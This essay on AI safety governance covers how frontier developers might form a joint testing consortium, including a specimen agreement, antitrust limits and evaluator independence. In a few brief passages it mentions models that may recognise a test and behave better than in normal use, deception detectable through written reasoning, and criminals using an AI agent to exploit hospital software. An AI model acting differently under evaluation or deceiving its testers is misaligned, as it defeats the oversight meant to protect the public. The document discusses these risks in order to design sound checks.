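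A company that falls below the threshold may still have millions of people using a dangerous model, so the agreement should separate the right to vote from the duty to submit models for testing. Birch could lose its vote a year after falling below the threshold, but its existing models would remain subject to testing for as long as customers use them. It should keep a say in decisions about its fees and its confidential information, since otherwise it would be paying for tests it had no control over.

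### Leaving and settling disputes

Members need a way to leave, because a company may refuse to join if it can't get out. But a member that can leave without notice can threaten to do so before every vote, and the others may have to pay for staff they hired on its behalf. A notice period of about six months gives them time to reduce their spending. During that time, the departing company should pay its share of existing commitments but lose its vote on new ones, since it won't have to live with the results.

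More seriously, a developer might leave to escape a bad report. If Cedar learns on Monday that its model has failed a test and can cancel its membership on Tuesday, the result will be published only if Cedar chooses to stay. The consortium should therefore finish any test that began before a developer gave notice and release the result under its usual rules, including reverse consensus if the members have adopted it.

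When Cedar leaves, it should keep the results for its own models. It can have a licence to keep using the joint tests, but not the unpublished questions, because it could train its models on them to get high scores. It must delete other members' confidential results and let an auditor check the deletion. Deletion can't make Cedar's engineers forget what they learned, so it is safer never to show them rivals' secrets. If Cedar has already seen the unpublished questions, it could pay for replacements.

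Some disagreements will need a neutral party to decide them. Koremenos found that only about half of the international agreements in her sample mention dispute resolution, and that the procedures in those agreements range from friendly negotiations to compulsory rulings. An AI consortium can probably do better, because companies are used to arbitration, in which they agree in advance to accept a private judge's decision.

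An arbitrator who tends to split the difference encourages both sides to make extreme demands. The agreement can instead require the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer. Suppose the cost formula sets Cedar's bill at about $12.2 million, Cedar offers $8 million and the others demand $14 million. The arbitrator would pick $14 million because it is closer to the formula's figure. Cedar would have won by offering $12 million, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

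Arbitration works best for questions of fact or calculation, such as whether Cedar's outside offer is real. It works much less well for deciding what would be fair after an unforeseen change, because the arbitrator would then be writing a new agreement for the members. Arbitration can also take months, so testing should continue in the meantime. If the members can't agree on an arbitrator, an outside body should appoint one, so that nobody can stop a case by blocking the appointment.

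### A specimen agreement

These clauses combine the devices for Alder, Birch and Cedar. The amounts come from the cost example, where a joint team cost $18 million in the first year.

| Clause | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Costs | In year one, Alder pays $7.5 million, Birch $6 million and Cedar $4.5 million. Later bills follow the same percentages unless clause 2 applies. |
| 2. Adjustment | Each year an independent accountant estimates what every member, and every smaller group of members, would pay outside. If any would save less than $0.5 million by staying, the accountant changes the bills by the smallest amount that restores this margin, and shares any reduction in proportion to the old bills. |
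| 3. Review | The members review all terms every two years. The agreement ends after six years unless all but one of them vote to renew it. |
| 4. Tests | A board of five independent evaluators adds or drops tests by three votes. A test that would raise the year's total cost by more than 10% also needs the votes of all but one member. |
| 5. Emergencies | Any two evaluators can order a test at once, using access that the developers have already granted and up to $1 million from a reserve. The test lapses after 30 days unless the board adopts it under clause 4. |
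| 6. Membership | A developer may join if its best model outperforms every other model in wide use for at least 12 months. It pays the midpoint between its stand-alone cost and the cost it adds. A member that falls behind keeps its vote for a year and must still submit models that customers use. |
| 7. Amendments | All but one of the members can amend the agreement. Changes to the margin in clause 2, the protection of secrets, the exit terms or this clause need everyone's consent. |
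| 8. Exit | A member gives six months' notice, pays for earlier commitments and loses its vote on new ones. The board completes and releases tests already under way. The member deletes other members' confidential data. |
| 9. Disputes | An arbitrator chooses between the parties' final offers within 30 days. An outside body appoints the arbitrator if the members haven't done so within ten days. Testing continues meanwhile. |

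In year two, Cedar overtakes the others with a new model that raises the joint bill to $26 million. Under the old percentages, Alder would pay $10.83 million, Birch $8.67 million and Cedar $6.5 million. Alder and Birch would pay $19.5 million together, although they could run their own team for $14 million. Clause 2 requires the accountant to reduce their combined share to $13.5 million. Alder then pays $7.5 million and Birch $6 million, as in year one, and Cedar pays $12.5 million. Cedar can't block the change because there is no vote. It will probably accept the bill, since testing on its own would cost it $16 million.

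Cedar may still ask for more votes because it pays almost half the costs. Giving it more votes would change the amendment clause, so Alder and Birch would both have to consent. If they refuse, Cedar keeps the protections it had as a smaller company but gets no extra power over tests of its own model.

The clauses fail if Cedar's outside option improves too much. Suppose its largest customers decide to accept a simpler test that Cedar can run alone for $11 million. Cedar will then pay at most $11 million and the other two at most $14 million, which leaves the group $1 million short even without the safety margin. No cost formula can close that gap, so the members have to reduce the cost of testing, find someone else to pay part of it or let Cedar leave under clause 8.

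In year three, a fourth lab, the new company Dogwood, builds a model good enough to qualify. Testing alone would cost Dogwood $7 million, while adding it to the joint team raises the bill by $4 million, from $26 million to $30 million. Under clause 6, Dogwood pays the midpoint of those two amounts, $5.5 million. The founders' total falls to $24.5 million. If they share the saving in proportion to their bills, Alder pays $7.07 million, Birch $5.65 million and Cedar $11.78 million.

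The founders can't keep Dogwood out merely because it is a competitor. If they dispute its benchmark scores, an arbitrator decides. The accountant has more to do because Dogwood's entry creates eight new possible groups, one of which might prefer to leave. It also shifts voting power without an amendment. Alder and Birch could previously outvote Cedar on most changes to the agreement, but with four members they need a third vote.

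**An urgent new hazard appears.** On a Monday, evaluators learn that criminals have used an AI agent to find and exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software. Two evaluators order a test that afternoon to see whether the members' models can do the same. They don't need a board meeting or a budget vote. By Thursday they have spent $800,000, tested every model they already have access to, and told all the members what they found.

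The evaluators can't test Cedar's newest model, because it is unreleased and Cedar has never granted access to it. Clause 5 doesn't let them demand access, and Cedar might refuse because it fears a leak. If it did, the evaluators could only tell the other members that they hadn't tested the model. The founders could prevent this by requiring each developer to grant limited access to any model its own staff already use, through an account that doesn't reveal how the model was trained. Cedar would be more likely to agree to this at the founding, when it had the least capable model of the three, than during an emergency.

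## How do competition law and evaluator independence limit these rules?

An agreement can suit every member and still be bad for everyone else. The cost and voting rules described so far mostly address whether a member would do better by leaving, not how the agreement affects customers, smaller developers and people an unsafe model could hurt. Competition law protects some of these outsiders, and independent evaluators protect others.

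### How members can harm outsiders

Suppose hospitals and banks stop buying AI models that lack a certificate from the consortium of Alder, Birch and Cedar. Dogwood, a smaller developer, now needs the certificate to compete. The founders could set the capability threshold for membership just above Dogwood's best model, or charge an entry fee it can't afford. All three would gain customers, so none would object.

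The founders could also choose tests that favour their own models. Suppose evaluators look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the founders' models all write out their reasoning and Dogwood's does not, Dogwood's model will fail even if it is honest. The founders may do this unintentionally, since people tend to design tests for the systems they know.

Weak tests are harder to detect than exclusion. If a stricter test would fail Birch's model today and might fail Alder's next year, all three founders may vote for an easier one, even if the vote must be unanimous. Dogwood won't complain if it can pass too. An excluded company that loses sales has a reason to sue, but customers may not learn that a certificate was worthless until something goes wrong. Competition law is therefore likely to work better against exclusion than against weak tests.

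### How steel companies packed a vote

The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a company can capture a safety standard without breaking the rules of the body that sets it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel tubing around electrical wires, and Indian Head wanted the 1981 edition to allow its plastic tubing as well. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

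Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubing, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's own recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the steel group's recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

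A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, and the law tripled that amount. Allied argued that it had in effect been lobbying governments, which American law generally protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because companies with money at stake had taken part in the decision of a private body of market participants.

A consortium therefore can't defend an exclusionary vote merely by showing that it followed its charter. It also needs admission rules that make it difficult to pack a vote. Votes should belong to organisations instead of individuals, and new members should wait before voting on standards. But closing membership altogether would exclude rivals again.

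A better solution is to open membership but limit the votes of each type of member. Suppose developers, evaluators and customers each have four votes as a group, and a new standard needs eight. The developers can neither adopt a standard alone nor block one that everyone else supports, and recruiting more developers doesn't give them more votes. This works only if the consortium checks who funds the evaluators, since Cedar could otherwise pay friendly evaluators to join.

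### What American law allows

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds "per se", which means they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show harm to competition, such as higher prices or fewer products. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can respond that they could have achieved it in a less harmful way. A joint test for hacking skills would probably survive, because it avoids duplicated work and lets customers compare models. A rule barring Dogwood from using the test would be harder to defend, since neither benefit depends on excluding Dogwood.

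Safety is a difficult defence to use in an antitrust case. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to argue that the law might not let agencies offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. A consortium therefore has a stronger defence if it argues that testing gives customers better information, rather than that competition makes AI dangerous.

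The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection to joint research, testing and production. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a winning plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. In some cases, a venture that wins can also recover its legal fees.

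Felstead thinks jointly designing red-teaming methods would probably qualify. But the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products. It also doesn't cover exchanges of cost and sales figures that the venture doesn't reasonably need, so the accountant in the specimen agreement should keep the members' cost estimates confidential and send each member only its bill.

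A 2004 amendment extended the Act to standards organisations with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The amendment protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so if Cedar packed a vote, it would still face triple damages.

Federal guidelines used to give companies more certainty. From 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held at most 20% of the market, or research ventures with at least three independent rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead doubts that the guidelines' limits would have helped the leading AI developers, which are few and large.

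In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Felstead's analysis and reforms

Felstead expects most joint testing to be lawful under the rule of reason. He worries that companies will avoid useful cooperation because an investigation would be expensive even if they were cleared. Private plaintiffs can also sue, whatever the federal agencies think.

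Agreements to pause are riskier. Felstead applies the law to the four versions in *Coordinated Pausing* and sees little risk if a developer pauses on its own initiative, and none if the law requires the pause. A contract among developers could count as an illegal restriction of output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor might have the same effect, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for having the agreement judged under the rule of reason.

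Competition law affects the earlier proposal to let two of five evaluators order a 14-day pause. If the pause covers only the model that failed, one company's result won't stop its competitors' sales. Even then, the founders would need legal advice before signing.

Felstead presents several reforms as starting points for discussion.

| Reform | What would change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the 1993 Act | Developers could agree to pauses tied to narrow safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process | Needs Congress |
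| Exempt information sharing | Exchanging information or help to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk would not violate antitrust law | Needs Congress |
| Issue new guidelines or a policy statement | Agencies would name safe forms of cooperation, or promise to judge them by the rule of reason | Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a new administration could change course |
| Request a business review letter | The Justice Department would say whether it currently intends to sue over a specific plan | It may decline to answer and can change its mind |

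The proposed exemption for information sharing borrows from a 2015 law on cybersecurity. It seems safer than an exception for pauses, because a warning about a vulnerability doesn't reduce what customers can buy. An exception for pauses would tempt companies that had fallen behind to find a safety reason for stopping the leader. The letter is the fastest option because it requires no new law, and it would suit a consortium that could show the department its full charter.

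### American officials and European rules

The question became urgent in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for slower frontier development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

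According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering guidance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that companies sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

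In November, most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The antitrust agencies don't seem to have published any guidance on AI safety as of December 2026.

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that bring benefits, share them fairly with consumers, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A separate exemption for joint research covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but not agreements to limit output.

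An open consortium that publishes its tests would fit these conditions fairly well, but a duty to pause would not, because it would bind members.

### Would a joint slowdown be safer?

The agreements that most worry antitrust lawyers may also reduce risk the most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The sooner a company builds AI that outperforms human experts, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

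Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. But a racing company counts only the harm to its own profits, and it may lose the prize if it waits. With N companies, it therefore accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning (7.5% per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (50%). For three companies the sum is about 8.3% a month. If the companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because delaying all of them wouldn't affect who won.

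| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One company slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the unlimited common rule takes 69. The White House Accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce risk only by improving safety work. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers risk by 21 percentage points, even though the companies respond by racing faster.

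Gan concludes that the model supports treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The companies could slow research and still compete for customers with their existing AI models. American law doesn't separate the two kinds of agreement as clearly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

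The model could be used to argue for keeping competitors out. In it, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three racing companies to 53% with two. But the model leaves out prices and the benefits to customers, so it can't show whether this reduction would justify a more concentrated industry.

Gan lists other limits of the model. Each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't react as a rival pulls ahead. Computing power grows at a fixed rate, there are no foreign competitors, and safety research doesn't speed up as total computing grows. The numbers are illustrative inputs, not estimates. The 75% racing risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the racing risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

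Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan reasonably expects a higher figure for a period of very rapid progress. The unlimited rule also nearly abolishes capability research. The more realistic version, with a 12-month limit, leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

### When the tested company pays

A lawful consortium can still publish misleading reports if its evaluators depend on the companies they test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an evaluator's fee should never depend on its findings. The paper adds that this isn't enough, because the evaluator may still expect to lose future work if its report is critical.

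Suppose Cedar pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, writing it costs the evaluator an average of $2.5 million in future fees, even though Cedar pays in full for this year's work.

Choosing the evaluator can bias the result without dishonesty. Suppose three honest evaluators tend to put the chance of a serious failure at 2%, 5% and 8%. If Cedar knows this, it will hire the one that usually says 2%. Customers then see a report by a respected evaluator and don't know that the other two would have estimated a higher risk.

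Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from six frontier developers would get 16.7% from each and exceed both limits. It would need other customers or another source of money.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers needs access to their models. Brundage and colleagues report that testing periods rarely last more than a few weeks, and that some companies substitute weaker models without notice when their systems are overloaded. Companies also often refuse to promise not to train on the test questions. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have seen these problems directly, but their employers would also benefit from more demand for audits.

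Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means. Apollo Research (2026) says evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings because the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use.

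But more access doesn't guarantee a useful report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised to give evaluators access. At a minimum, the founding agreement should require each report to list what the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused. Readers could then tell a model that passed a thorough test from one that nobody examined closely.

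### What FINRA's example offers

FINRA, the American brokerage regulator that inspired the planned Standards Authority, shows that an industry can pay for its own supervision without letting each company choose its supervisor. Brokerage firms pay FINRA fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on its board. Firms elect seven of the industry governors. Three of those seats are for small firms, one is for medium-sized firms and three are for large firms, so the biggest firms can't fill them all.

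Critics point out that the industry still funds FINRA and that its public governors may have spent their careers in finance. FINRA also missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, years before the authorities stopped him. A regulator that keeps the fines it collects could also have a reason to punish too often.

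FINRA's defenders answer that a brokerage firm can't dismiss its examiner or withhold its fees after a bad inspection. FINRA says it doesn't rely on fines when it sets its operating budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission also reviews FINRA's disciplinary decisions.

This defence depends on compulsory membership, which the planned Authority lacks, but a voluntary body could still copy the public majority on the board.

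### Four ways to protect evaluators

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a public fund or an industry levy, rather than the tested company, could pay evaluators. They don't recommend one system because there is little evidence about which works best. In a consortium, members could pay into a pool under any of the earlier cost formulas, and an administrator could pay evaluators a fixed fee for each test.

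Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. If one of six evaluators is too friendly to Cedar and the administrator draws two at random, the friendly one is on the team a third of the time, always with another evaluator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that gives some support for combining these two remedies. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, random assignment may not account for most of the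 improvement. Pollution measurements are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

Seats for public members and published dissents address decisions that evaluators and members make together. Public members can object when every developer likes a weak test. Published dissents let readers see, for example, that two of five evaluators thought a model was too dangerous to release.

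| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A developer stops paying after a bad report | Developers may vote to shrink the whole pool |
| Random assignment | A developer picks the mildest evaluator | Few evaluators may have the necessary skills |
| Public seats | Developers settle on standards that suit only themselves | Public members may lack expertise or have industry ties |
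| Published dissents | A majority hides a serious disagreement | Developers may retaliate against dissenters or claim that the details are secret |

Pooled fees and random assignment seem the most useful measures to adopt first, because together they remove the developer's control over how evaluators are paid and chosen. Dissents become more valuable once evaluators can write them without risking their jobs. None of these measures secures access to the model, so the agreement also needs minimum access rights that a developer can't withdraw during a test.

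### Should the industry regulate itself?

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the companies have most of the relevant expertise, as Fortune (2026) acknowledges in a piece favouring outside verification. Company engineers can update a test in days, while a new law may take years. A shared body could also stop developers from competing for the most lenient evaluator.

Government testing isn't necessarily more open. The Cato Institute (2026) criticized a White House evaluation framework because outsiders couldn't learn which companies it covered, what criteria it used or who its "trusted partners" were.

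Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". History supports such criticism. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey points out that industry groups have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and the *Allied Tube* case is one example.

Critics can also accept that the companies are sincere, since even a sincere developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable when caution reduces its sales and an accident mostly hurts other people. The Fortune piece supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. It argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw experts into it.

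The supporters' case is strongest for designing tests, where inside knowledge matters most, and much weaker for deciding which results count as a pass, who may join and what the public learns. Founders who want to start before Congress acts could let their engineers propose tests while giving public members and independent evaluators a majority of the votes on the other decisions. Some developers might refuse to join on these terms.
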